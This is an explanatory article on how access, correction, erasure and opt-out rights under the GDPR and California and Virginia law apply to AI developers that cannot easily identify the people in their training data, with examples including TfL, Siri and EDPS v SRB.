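# Data rights that require identifying people: access, correction and opt-out requests against AI models and agents

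## Why a data request needs an identity

Data subject rights let people find out what an organisation holds about them, have it corrected or erased, or refuse some use of it. In European law, the data subject is the person the data is about, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. These legal rights work best where records are filed by name. A bank that receives a request looks up the customer and prints the file. The developer of an AI model usually has no such file, because it trains on text or images gathered in bulk and rarely records whose they are.

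Suppose Orla Brandt asks a chatbot about a car crash in her town and reads that she was the driver, when she was the passenger. She asks the developer to show her what it has about her, correct the mistake and stop using her data. The developer trained its model on billions of scraped web pages and has no list of the people in them. Her name may be on one page or on four hundred, some of those pages may be about other women with the same name, and some pages about her may not name her. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, this situation is common because the provider of an AI system has in principle no need to identify the people in its training dataset. To help her, the developer would have to link her to scattered pieces of text, which it has never had a reason to do.

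### The rights in Europe and California

In Europe, her letter relies on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, whose rights Singh and Cobbe (2019) describe in *The security implications of data subject rights*. The right of access (Article 15) lets her find out whether the controller is processing data about her and, if so, get a copy and learn the purposes, the recipients and the storage period. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain cases, such as when the controller had no legal ground for holding sensitive data about her. The right to object (Article 21) is the nearest European form of an opt-out. It applies when the controller relies on a legitimate interest or a public task. She must give grounds that relate to her particular situation, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling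 reasons to continue. The controller normally has one month to answer, and up to two more if requests are complex or numerous.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives California residents rights to know, correct and delete their data, and to opt out of its sale or sharing, as California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* explains. The opt-out is narrower than the European right to object. "Sharing" here means disclosure for targeted advertising, and a developer that only trains its own model on scraped pages does not obviously sell or share anything. The deletion right has not covered data that a business got from a third party, as CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) points out. Senate Bill 923 closes that gap. CalMatters (2026) lists it as enacted on 27 September 2026, and Sourcepoint's *California’s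 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its starting date. A larger exclusion remains for "publicly available" information, which the CCPA does not count as personal and which includes anything a business reasonably believes to come lawfully from widely distributed media. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) would have narrowed this exclusion, but a committee held it back in August 2026. If Orla lived in California and the developer got her story from a newspaper site, she would probably have no right over that page.

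### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

All these rights apply to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Information can qualify without including a name, and Singh and Cobbe mention device IDs and IP addresses as possible examples. Here is one record about the crash in three forms.

| Form | The record |
|---|---|
| Personal | Orla Brandt, 52, of Mill Lane, Carrick, was driving when her car left the road on 3 March 2019. She broke a wrist. |
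| Pseudonymised | Person 40718, 52, of Carrick, was driving when her car left the road on 3 March 2019. She broke a wrist. (A separate, locked file gives 40718 as Orla Brandt of Mill Lane.) |
| Anonymous | Of the 212 people hurt on the county's roads in 2019, 31 broke a wrist. |

In pseudonymised data, a code or alias replaces the direct identifiers, so linking a record to a person takes extra information, which the controller must keep separate. Such data generally remains personal data. Under the test in the regulation's preamble, reprinted in Convert's *Recital 26 GDPR*, data is personal if the controller or anybody else could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", which include singling one person out of a group. Destroying the locked file alone would therefore not make the middle row anonymous, because anyone with a newspaper archive could identify Orla from the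 date, the town and the broken wrist. The bottom row is anonymous because nobody could trace the number 31 back to her. Her request may require re-identification, which here means linking the middle row to her again.

Whether data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised records may be personal data for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the person. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Pseudonymization (Article 4(5) GDPR)* cites the same judgment for the point that pseudonymisation lowers the risk of linking data to a person without removing it. California's closest term to "anonymous" is "deidentified", which covers data that nobody can reasonably link to a particular consumer. The business must also promise publicly not to re-identify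 the data and bind any recipient by contract to the same rules.

### Verifying, matching and remembering

Between Orla's letter and a finished answer lie up to three acts of linking, and discussions of data rights often run them together.

Identity verification links the letter to a person, since the writer could be Orla, an insurer, or a former husband who wants to see what is on file. Record matching links that person to records by determining which of the pages that mention an Orla Brandt are about her. Remembering links an old request to new data. When the developer scrapes the web again next spring, it will collect the newspaper page and its mistake again unless it has kept a record of her request. For people who have opted out, this record is usually a suppression list.

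Verifying who someone is, matching her to her data and remembering her request are separate tasks, and a controller can do one well and still fail at the others. A passport shows that the requester's name is Orla Brandt, but not which pages are about her. Someone who posts under a username may be able to point the developer to her posts without giving her legal name, and the CNIL accepts a username or a picture as information that can help a controller find a person's data. If verification fails, a stranger can get a fuller file on Orla than any ordinary use of the service would show, or can have it erased. If matching fails, the right person gets the wrong data. Singh and Cobbe mention a reported case in which the response to one person's access request contained data about another requester. If the controller fails to remember the request, it does what she asked and later undoes it without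 noticing.

Different rights call for different combinations.

| Right | Verify who is asking | Match records | Remember afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, or right to know | California: yes. GDPR: if in reasonable doubt | Yes | No, apart from a log of the request |
| Correction | As for access | Yes | Yes, if the same error can arrive again |
| Erasure, or deletion | As for access | Yes | Yes, if collection continues |
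| Objection (GDPR) | If in reasonable doubt | Yes | Yes, if collection or use continues |
| Opt-out of sale or sharing (California) | No | Yes | Yes |

Opt-outs, in the last row, are the exception. CalPrivacy's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the detailed rules under the CCPA, require businesses to verify people who ask to know, correct or delete their data, but forbid them to demand verification for an opt-out. For an opt-out, a business may ask for a name if it needs one to find the data, but may not insist on a photograph of the person holding a driving licence. The difference makes sense because an impostor who gets a copy of Orla's file learns her private information, while opting her out of data sales would mostly benefit her.

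An example in the regulations shows that an opt-out can work with little identity matching. Caleb visits a shop's website without logging in, and his browser automatically sends an opt-out signal. The shop knows the browser only by an identifier, and it must stop selling and sharing the data tied to that identifier. It cannot extend the opt-out to Caleb's customer account, because it does not know that the browser and the account are both his. The shop may invite him to identify himself so that the opt-out covers more of his data, but it must honour the signal even if he ignores the invitation.

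To correct data properly, a business also has to remember the correction. In another of the regulations' examples, a business regularly updates its records with data bought from brokers, companies that trade in information about people they have no dealings with. When the business corrects an error, it must also make sure that the next delivery does not overwrite the correction. Orla's problem is similar, with the next web crawl in place of the broker's delivery. After deleting someone's data, a business may keep a record of the request so that the data stays deleted, which means it still holds some information about that person.

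### The dataset and the model

The developer might hold data about Orla in two places, the training dataset and the model, and a request works differently for each.

The dataset is a collection of files, and her newspaper page is a stretch of text in one of them. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which together turn a passage of text into a guess at the next word or piece of a word. The numbers start out random. In training, software feeds the model a batch of text from the dataset, compares its guesses with what really comes next, and calculates how the error would change if each parameter went up or down slightly. Then it moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the step is

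θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error on that batch, ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η for a small step size. Training consists of a great many such steps.

If the page about the crash occurs once in the dataset, it may go through this procedure in a single batch with many unrelated texts and contribute to one small shift in the model's numbers. Every later shift builds on the earlier ones, so without that page, they would all have come out slightly differently. Nobody can therefore simply remove the page's contribution afterwards. The CNIL calls the contribution of each piece of data "diffuse" and notes that researchers are still studying ways to trace it. The model no longer needs the dataset after training, so the chatbot would answer as before even if the developer erased every page it had scraped.

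Some of the text nevertheless remains in the model. Memorisation is a model's retention of training data in a form that someone can extract. The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources can generally supply information about real people, especially public figures. European data rights apply to a model unless it is anonymous. In *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, Francis, Do and Gray describe an amendment to California's definitions under which personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. They note that the change leaves ambiguities about how to apply existing rights to language models.

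If Orla's access request concerns the dataset, the developer can send her a copy of the text once it has found the page. If the request concerns the model, there is no passage to copy, so the CNIL advises the developer to question the model with chosen prompts and give her the outputs that contain her data, or else to tell her that memorisation remains possible. Correcting the dataset does not change a model that already exists. Orla could receive a truthful letter saying that the developer has corrected her data, then open the chatbot and again read that she was driving. The CNIL therefore recommends that controllers state whether they have interpreted a request as concerning the training data or the model.

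The mistake may also be in neither. Many chatbots add results from a web search or a company database to the user's question before the model answers, so the error may come from a page the system just fetched. Or the model may have put together a plausible sentence from patterns in other people's accidents, in which case no record of Orla as the driver exists.

### The paradox

When an organisation knows less about whose data it holds, it protects those people better but can do less for any one of them. A link between records and people is as useful to a thief, a curious employee or someone with a court order as it is to the person making a request. A tool that can find one person by name among billions of pages can also find everyone else by name, including people who never wrote to the developer.

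In an example from the CNIL, a developer blurs the faces in an image dataset, as the duty to hold no more personal data than necessary may require. The developer does not have to keep the originals just so that people can later ask for their pictures. The blurring protects everyone in the dataset but leaves them little to request. This effect predates AI models, and Singh and Cobbe cite earlier research in which companies used privacy-enhancing technology only to keep data confidential, which made it harder for people to exercise their rights.

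A request can even give a company identifying data it didn't have before. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues sent access requests on behalf of one researcher to 454 data brokers on California's official register between late 2024 and early 2025. Only 57% responded. Most of the brokers held nothing on the researcher, who still had to give every one of them identifying details for verification. Those brokers now had at least the researcher's identity and a record of the request. The study covers one requester and one industry, but with AI developers, as with brokers, people usually can't tell before asking whether the company has any data about them.

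The paradox depends on the ignorance being real. The developer of the model that described Orla as the driver does not know whose data it has, but only because nobody has built an index. Her name is still on the page, and anybody who obtains the dataset can search for it. The developer's ignorance therefore puts her at a disadvantage while giving her hardly any of the protection that people with blurred faces get. So "we cannot identify you" should be judged differently when a developer has removed the identifiers than when it has never looked. That answer is also not always final. Article 11 of the GDPR can excuse a controller that shows it is unable to identify Orla, but she can still provide the information that identifies her, such as the address of the newspaper page if she knows it.

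## When the law excuses an organisation from identifying people

Article 11 of the GDPR covers controllers that hold personal data without needing to know whose it is. They do not have to gather names just to answer requests. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, treats this as one application of data minimisation, the principle that a controller should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. But a developer cannot dismiss a request from Orla Brandt just by replying that it does not know who Orla Brandt is. The excuse has conditions, which are set out in Article 11 itself, in Article 12(2), on when a controller may refuse a request, and in Recital 57, a passage of the preamble about information that the requester offers.

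### Article 11 step by step

1. The controller's purpose must not require it to identify the person, or must no longer require it. A developer that trains a language model wants examples of how people write, and it does not care who was driving in Carrick. If the same developer bills Orla for a subscription, it needs to know who she is, so Article 11 cannot excuse it from finding her account. The controller has to justify its answer, because the GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating that they comply. If it succeeds, it has no duty to "maintain, acquire or process additional information" for the sole purpose of complying. The British version of the article, *Processing which does not require identification*, has the same wording.

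2. The controller must show that it is not in a position to identify the requester. Never having needed her name is not enough. If the developer's staff can type "Orla Brandt" and "Carrick" into a search tool and get the newspaper page, they can probably identify her. Orla does not have to prove that they can.

3. The controller must tell her that it cannot identify her, if it is able to reach her. Since she has written a letter, it usually is. It has a month to give its reasons. Her rights under Articles 15 to 20, which include access, correction and erasure, then stop applying.

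4. Orla may supply more information, and the burden is now hers. Under Recital 57, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11* reprints, the controller should not refuse what she offers. The recital mentions log-in credentials as one way to identify oneself. Orla's chatbot password would lead the developer to her own conversations but not to the newspaper page, for which the page's web address would be more useful.

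5. If the information is enough, her rights revive and the controller must deal with the request in the ordinary way. If it is not enough, Article 12(2) lets the controller refuse, but again only if it demonstrates that it cannot identify her.

A controller with reasonable doubts that the writer really is Orla can ask for proof under Article 12(6).

The burden of proof protects Orla less than it seems to, because she has to say where she appears in a dataset she has never seen, while the developer, which has the dataset, judges whether her answer is good enough. She can complain to a regulator if she thinks the developer has given up too easily, but she will rarely have evidence of what a better search would have found.

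Articles 11 and 12(2) treat objections differently. Article 11 sets aside the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access and erasure, but not the right to object, which is in Article 21. Article 12(2), however, lets a controller refuse to act on a request under any of Articles 15 to 22, including an objection, if it shows that it cannot identify the person. The most sensible reading is that the developer still has to respect Orla's objection wherever it can do so without identifying her. For example, if she objects to the use of everything on her blog, the developer can leave the blog's address out of its next crawl without working out who she is.

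The GDPR also doesn't settle how much work a controller must do with the information it gets. Veale, Binns and Ausloos (2018) raise this problem in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash*. They suggest looking to the factors that already decide whether someone is identifiable, such as cost, time and available technology. If researchers published a reliable re-identification tool, controllers could hardly call the technology unavailable, although thieves could use it too. For comparison, they cite Ally Financial, an American lender with racially discriminatory car-loan prices. To compensate Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, Ally had to use census data to estimate who they were. A rough estimate may be good enough for paying compensation, but it is much worse for answering an access request, because a wrong match gives one person's file to another.

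### The American provisions

Section 1798.145(j) of the CCPA contains a similar excuse. A business need not re-identify or link information that it does not ordinarily keep in a form that counts as personal, or retain information that it would otherwise have thrown away. It also need not keep data in linkable form, or acquire any data or technology, in order to match a verifiable request to a person. The provision does not require the business to invite the requester to send more information.

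Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, a model for many other state laws, has two exemptions. Under the first, a controller may decline a request if it cannot reasonably link the request to the data, or if doing so would be unreasonably burdensome. To qualify, it must also not use the data to recognise or respond to that person, combine it with other data about them, or sell it. Under the second, the rights to access, correct, delete and obtain a copy do not apply to pseudonymous data if the controller can show that it keeps the identifying information separately, under controls that prevent it from accessing that information.

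The pseudonymous-data exemption leads to a different result from European law. Suppose an insurer keeps a record under the number 40718, and a locked file in another department shows that 40718 is Orla Brandt. In Europe, the record is still personal data for the insurer because it also holds that file, and it would struggle to show that it is not in a position to identify her. In Virginia, she has no right to see, correct or delete the record if the controls on the locked file are good enough.

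| | GDPR | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What excuses the organisation | Its purpose does not require identification, and it cannot identify the person | It does not ordinarily keep the data as personal information, or would have to make it linkable | It cannot reasonably link the data and meets the limits on use and sale, or it keeps the key out of its own reach |
| Who has to prove it | The controller | The provision contains no rule on proof | The controller, expressly so for pseudonymous data |
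| Can more information from the requester revive the rights? | Yes | The provision does not provide for it | The exemptions do not provide for it |
| Does the excuse reach an opt-out or objection? | Only if the controller shows that it cannot identify the person | The rule on linking requests covers "verifiable" requests, which opt-outs are not | The pseudonymous-data exemption does not; the exemption for requests that are hard to link can |

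So an organisation can avoid an access request more easily than an opt-out from future use of someone's data. To honour an opt-out such as Caleb's signal, it may need to know only a browser identifier or a website's address.

Being able to revive a request matters most to someone like Orla. If she sends a European developer the address of the newspaper page, the developer must at least consider whether it can now find her. A Californian developer could argue that it has no duty to acquire technology to link her letter to the page, and she would have no sentence like the one in Recital 57 to cite. The argument might never come up, because California and Virginia both exclude much publicly available information from their definitions of personal data.

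### Designs that remove rights and leave the risk

A company can make itself unable to identify people by the way it builds its systems. Veale and colleagues argue that some designs meant to protect privacy do this, while leaving data that an outsider could still re-identify. The GDPR requires "data protection by design", which means building its principles and safeguards for people's rights into a system from the start. Veale and colleagues think engineers have mostly taken this to mean keeping data confidential. Their two main examples predate the GDPR's application in May 2018, so they are evidence about design but don't show how a court would apply Article 11.

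In late 2016, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transit agency, ran a four-week trial in which it recorded phones trying to connect to the Wi-Fi at 54 stations. It collected more than 500 million connection requests, each containing the phone's MAC address, a hardware number similar to a serial number. TfL turned every address into a code by hashing it, a one-way calculation that always produces the same output from the same input. Because an attacker could hash every possible address and compare the results, TfL first added a secret string, called a salt, to each one. It seems to have used the same salt throughout, and it destroyed the salt on the day collection ended.

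If Orla had travelled through London during the trial and afterwards sent TfL her phone's MAC address, TfL could not have found her records, because without the salt it could not have recomputed her code. But her journeys would all have shared one code. Someone who knew she was at Victoria at 8.05 on Monday, at Oxford Circus that evening and at two other stations later in the week could look for the code that appears in all four places. Veale and colleagues cite research in which four points in space and time were enough to single out the vast majority of people in a location dataset.

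Under Article 11, Orla could offer TfL the same four journeys herself. TfL would then have to be sure enough of the match to hand over a month of somebody's movements. The argument's central point is that TfL needs more certainty than a thief, who can tolerate many wrong matches. If TfL sent Orla another passenger's journeys, it would probably break the law it was trying to obey. Some phones also change their MAC addresses regularly to prevent tracking. In one study that Veale and colleagues cite, attempts to identify such phones succeeded about 20% to 50% of the time, which might be enough for a thief but is too low to answer an access request reliably.

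When TfL refused to publish its dataset under freedom of information law, it called the data personal because other people might match it with other datasets. But it considered the same data anonymous when it explained why it could not answer access requests. Passengers therefore could not see their data, and could not assume it was harmless.

The other example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Veale asked Apple for his Siri data in 2017, and Apple refused. Apple stored recordings under a random identifier separate from the customer's Apple account, and it replied that it had built no tool to retrieve them. But the identifier stayed the same until the user switched Siri off, and Apple's servers kept it with details such as the user's contacts and family relationships. An outsider could compare those details with social media to work out who the user was. Google had a nearly identical service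 and let its users search and manage their recordings.

Veale and colleagues argue that Article 11 would not excuse a system like Siri. Apple used the identifier to give each user a personalised service. That purpose required it to tell users apart, so Apple would fail the first step of the Article 11 test. This seems right, because a company that recognises someone well enough to personalise her service should not be able to refuse her request for her data by saying it cannot identify her. Their reading also limits the excuse considerably.

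They propose parallel systems to serve people's rights. Apple could have stored account names beside Siri identifiers in a separate database, or let users read the identifier on their own phones. They concede that a central list would be valuable to thieves and would make it harder for Apple to tell the police that it cannot help. Recital 64 of the GDPR also discourages controllers from keeping data solely to answer possible requests. But they also cite the EU Court of Justice's 2009 *Rijkeboer* judgment. After a year, Rotterdam deleted its records of who had received residents' basic data, though it kept the data itself for longer. The court held that this was not a fair balance unless storing the records for longer would burden the city excessively. So controllers are not entirely free to delete what people need to exercise their rights.

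The case for a parallel system is stronger for Siri than for TfL, because Apple already held both the accounts and the identifiers. If TfL had kept its salt, anybody who obtained it could have looked up any phone whose MAC address they knew. Veale and colleagues want controllers to weigh the choice openly in a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. They do not claim that access should always take priority, but they want controllers to warn people in advance if a design will make them lose their rights. They base this duty to warn partly on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which is an inventive reading.

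### How regulators apply Article 11 to AI

Orla's developer has not hashed or blurred anything and merely lacks an index. Regulators differ in how much sympathy they show for that position.

France's CNIL states in guidance, whose English text dates from 5 January 2026, that developers need not keep identifying data solely to serve requests, as its example of the blurred faces illustrates. Nor must they keep metadata or detailed source records that might have helped to find someone, although they must still document their sources in general terms. A developer that cannot identify people need not keep the training data to serve their requests either. It may even delete the identifiers people would need to withdraw their consent, if those people knew this beforehand and agreed to it.

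In return, the CNIL recommends that developers plan for the fourth step by telling people which extra details would help, for instance to distinguish two women with the same name. Developers may use those details only to handle the request. The CNIL also applies Article 11 to models that contain personal data. It expects that developers will be able to show that they cannot identify people in a model, unless it is obvious that the model contains a particular person's data. This judgement is based on current technology, and the CNIL warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can refuse today.

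The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is more suspicious. Its December 2024 consultation response, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, warns organisations not to use Article 11 to avoid their obligations. They must assess case by case whether they can identify someone, tell the person if they cannot, and offer easy ways to send more information. Technology trade bodies had argued that if a developer cannot identify the people behind the data in a model, the data is not personal. That argument goes much further than Article 11. If it is correct, data protection law does not apply to the data, so the developer does not have to tell Orla that it cannot identify her or let her send more information.

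The ICO also reported that it had received no "clear and verifiable evidence" from developers or the wider industry of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights. This is limited evidence about the industry, because only three of the consultation's 28 responses came from the technology sector, while eleven came from the creative industries. Still, any developer with a working system had good reason to describe it. The ICO added that an organisation without effective tools for answering requests may be processing data unlawfully, depending on its legal ground for the processing.

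The CNIL starts from the duty not to keep unnecessary data, and the ICO from the duty to design systems that respect people's rights. They would probably agree about the blurred faces, but the ICO's warning fits Orla's developer better. Neither regulator would let the developer ignore the web address if Orla sent it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities agree common positions, published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026. The draft restates Article 11 for developers that train on scraped data and advises them to filter out identifiers such as telephone numbers and, where feasible, to anonymise or pseudonymise what remains. These measures protect people but also make them harder to find afterwards.

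The draft also gives developers a reason to help with requests when they can. Most private developers that scrape the web rely on legitimate interest, the legal ground that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer uses only text that people have clearly made public, limits what its model can memorise and repeat, lists its sources, and helps people exercise their rights "when reidentification is possible". The EDPB thinks such a developer generally passes the balancing test. A developer that never builds a way to find people could still try to invoke Article 11, but it would have one fewer safeguard to count in its favour.

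Two other examples concern the duty to notify people that a developer has collected their data, and they indicate when the EDPB accepts a developer's claim that it doesn't know who those people are. One developer gathers posts from forums and social media going back 20 years, without direct identifiers. It may publish a general notice, because contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. Another collects the discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names and email addresses, and must inform each of them. Orla's newspaper page falls between the two, since it has her name but no way to contact her. That may excuse the developer from notifying her individually, but it does little to excuse it from searching for her data once she makes a request.

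The EDPB acknowledges that a scraper may find it hard to determine exactly whose data it has, but still holds the scraper accountable. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the draft, welcomes this acknowledgement but objects that the requirements do not always change to reflect it. Article 11 already adjusts the duties of access and erasure to what the controller can do, so the objection is stronger for duties that continue whether or not the controller can identify people. Even a developer that cannot find Orla needs a legal ground for using her data and must keep it secure.

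### When data is personal for only one of its holders

Article 11 applies only if the controller has personal data. If the data is not personal in an organisation's hands, the organisation does not need the excuse. The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025) concerns this boundary between personal and non-personal data.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular under resolution and transferred its shares to a buyer. It later invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. The SRB gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte for analysis. Only the SRB could connect the codes with names. Some participants complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would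 get their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them and treated the comments as personal data in Deloitte's hands too.

The CJEU held that the comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify who wrote them in some other way, such as by checking them against other information. A means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the real risk of identification is insignificant. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the courts interpret its matching provisions in the same way as the GDPR's.

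According to the CJEU's press release, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the SRB still had to mention Deloitte when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone, because the duty to tell people who will receive their data is part of the relationship between them and the organisation that collects it. The court set aside the lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

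Suppose the county's road-safety office has the record of person 40718 and the key to it. It sends the coded record, without the key, to an AI developer that wants to predict injuries from accidents. Orla can make her access request to the county. Whether she has rights against the developer depends on what other information the developer has. If it has also scraped the local newspaper, it can match the date, the town and the broken wrist against the paper's reports, and the record is personal data for the developer. For a company that trains on much of the public web, the condition about other information will often be the hard one to meet. The county could help by sending less detail, for example "woman in her fifties, broken wrist, 2019".

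The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, turns the judgment into a test of whether someone could isolate one individual's record, link it with other data, or infer information about that individual. If none of these is possible, the data is safely anonymous; otherwise, the organisation has to examine further whether anyone could single a person out. The EDPB considers people identifiable when somebody can distinguish them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. An organisation may run the test separately for each holder of the data, according to what that holder can do, or take the simpler and stricter course of ignoring the differences between holders.

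Under the draft, if the developer trains the model on the county's behalf and under its instructions, the data is personal for both, because the test is applied from the county's point of view. Only a recipient that sets its own purposes, such as an independent research institute using a hospital's coded records, can rely on its own inability to identify people. Guidance on pseudonymisation is less advanced. In July 2026 the EDPB was still citing the consultation draft of January 2025, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes an event at which 115 participants discussed, among other things, what the judgment means for that guidance.

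Orla is worse off with a developer for which her record is not personal data than with one that Article 11 excuses. The excused developer must still answer her, consider any details she sends, and comply with the rest of the GDPR, while the other need do none of this. *Pseudonymized data, personal data*, by the Spanish law firm Garrigues, raises the problem that a recipient may be materially unable to respond to an access or erasure request. If Orla's letter gives the date of the crash and her injury, the developer has an easy way to find her record that it may have lacked before. That might make the record personal from then on, but the judgment does not settle the question.

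If the developer gives the coded records to a company that can identify Orla, the records become personal data for that company and, indirectly, for the developer. A developer that intends to publish its training data therefore has to consider whether people who download it could identify anyone in it.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending parts of these rules in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Three of the proposed amendments concern whether a developer must identify anyone.

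The Commission proposes to amend the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. This resembles the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. But under the proposal, information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person, whereas the court treats data as indirectly personal for a controller that makes it available to such a recipient. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the new definition, arguing that it goes beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

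The Commission would gain the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations. This would give developers a firmer basis for decisions than case-by-case assessment. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to this power too, because the Commission would in effect be deciding how far data protection law extends.

The third proposal would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people concerned outweigh the developer's. As a safeguard, those people would get an unconditional right to object. Orla could object without giving reasons relating to her particular situation, and the developer could not refuse by citing compelling grounds to continue.

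The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate legislation, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The GDPR stays as it is until the Council and the European Parliament adopt the same text, so Orla still has to give grounds for an objection, and *EDPS v SRB* still governs what counts as personal data.

The proposals on the definition and on objections would have opposite effects on Orla's rights. An unconditional right to object would remove the argument over her reasons, but the developer would still have to work out which pages are about her. The new right could make a real difference for the newspaper page, which names her. But under the new definition, the GDPR might not apply to the county's coded record when it is held by a developer that can't identify her, and she would then have no right to object to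 the developer's use of it.

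## Checking that the person asking is who they claim to be

Even if the developer accepts that it can probably find Orla Brandt's data, it still has to decide whether she sent the letter. Her former husband could have written it, since he knows her date of birth, her old addresses and which wrist she broke. If the developer sends him her data, it causes a data breach. If Orla did send the letter and the developer refuses her request, it denies her a legal right. If it will not reply until she sends a passport, a utility bill and a selfie, she has to hand over more personal data to use that right.

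A stricter check usually stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine people. Suppose a company gets 1,000 genuine requests and five from impostors, and adds a check that stops four of the impostors but also rejects one in ten genuine people. The check prevents four breaches and shuts out 100 people. That may be worthwhile for medical records, but hardly for a list of advertising categories. Requiring a login mostly avoids the trade-off, because logging in is easy for the account holder and hard for anyone else. But people whose data a company has scraped or bought usually have no account with it.

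### How a check can fail

*Security Analysis of Subject Access Request Procedures* (Boniface, Fouad and colleagues, 2019) sets out a threat model for access requests, which lists the possible harms and how someone could cause them. The three harms are data breach, privacy invasion and denial of access. The model covers malicious organisations as well as malicious requesters.

| Harm | How it happens | In Orla's case |
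|---|---|---|
| Data breach | Impersonation: someone poses as the person | Her former husband writes in her name and gets her file |
| Data breach | Incorrect disclosure: the right person gets someone else's data | Orla proves who she is and gets pages about another Orla Brandt |
| Privacy invasion | Abusive identity check: the organisation asks for irrelevant or unnecessary information | She asks about posts she wrote under a username, and the developer wants her passport |
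| Denial of access | The organisation says that it cannot authenticate her | The developer replies that nothing she sends could prove the posts are hers |

The passport request is abusive because the developer never knew the name behind the username and so has nothing to compare the passport with. It would learn Orla's legal name and still not know whether she wrote the posts. A government department that already knows someone's legal identity can reasonably ask for a passport, and Boniface and colleagues do not object to passports in general. The proof should match something that the organisation already holds and that an impostor could not easily get.

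Even a perfect identity check would not stop a company from disclosing someone else's data if it matches records incorrectly. In their first study of data brokers, van Kempen and colleagues describe a company that sent the researcher a report on the researcher's car insurance. The report included a housemate's policy number and most of the housemate's driving-licence number. One half of the report hid the first five of the licence number's eight characters and the other half hid the last four, so the researcher could read seven of them.

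### What the rules allow

In Europe, Article 12(6) of the GDPR lets a controller ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts, so it should not routinely demand a passport from everybody. Recital 64 says controllers should use "all reasonable measures" to verify identity, but neither provision lists which measures are reasonable. Singh and Cobbe, who draw on British guidance from before the GDPR, give the example of a customer who writes from an email address the company knows but wants the data sent to an unfamiliar postal address, a request the company would be wise to question. They also expect more care where a mistake would do more harm, as with health records.

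National regulators have given inconsistent advice on how to check a requester's identity. Boniface and colleagues compared the advice that 28 European data protection authorities gave the public. Four of them, in Belgium, Bulgaria, Ireland and Spain, expected a copy of an official document by default, while six recommended minimizing the data used for authentication. The researchers found no authority that explained to controllers how to authenticate a requester. Bulgaria's authority warned people that a copy of an identity card is sensitive, but on the same page accepted that a controller could ask for one.

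The EDPB has since issued guidelines on the right of access. Responding to its consultation in *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*, Lauradoux and Santos (2022) complained that the authorities gave differing recommendations and asked for disproportionate or unnecessary documents. Lauradoux (2022) writes in *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* that the EDPB criticises the use of identity documents in the guidelines but still accepts it in some cases, depending on what the controller already knows about the person.

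California's rules are more exact. Van Kempen and colleagues explain that when someone without an account asks which categories of data a business holds, the business must verify them to a "reasonable degree of certainty" by matching at least two reliable data points. A data point is a fact that the requester supplies and the business already has, such as a previous address. If the person asks for the specific pieces of data, the business must match at least three data points and the person must sign a declaration under penalty of perjury. For deletion and correction, the regulations allow either level of certainty, depending on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a false request could do. A business may not require people to open an account to send a request, and it may require a notarised statement only if it pays the cost. It may not use what they send for any other purpose.

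California bans businesses from verifying the identity of people who make opt-out requests. A business that files its records by email address can still ask for the address on an opt-out form, but it cannot email a code to check that the requester controls the address.

Three matching facts are not always better proof than one, although a fixed number is easy to administer. Orla's former husband could supply her name, birthday and previous address, but would have much more trouble reading a code sent to her phone. The signed declaration might deter him because the police could find him, but it would do little to deter an anonymous thief. California also limits what a successful impostor can obtain: businesses must not disclose driving-licence numbers or other government identification numbers in response to a request to know.

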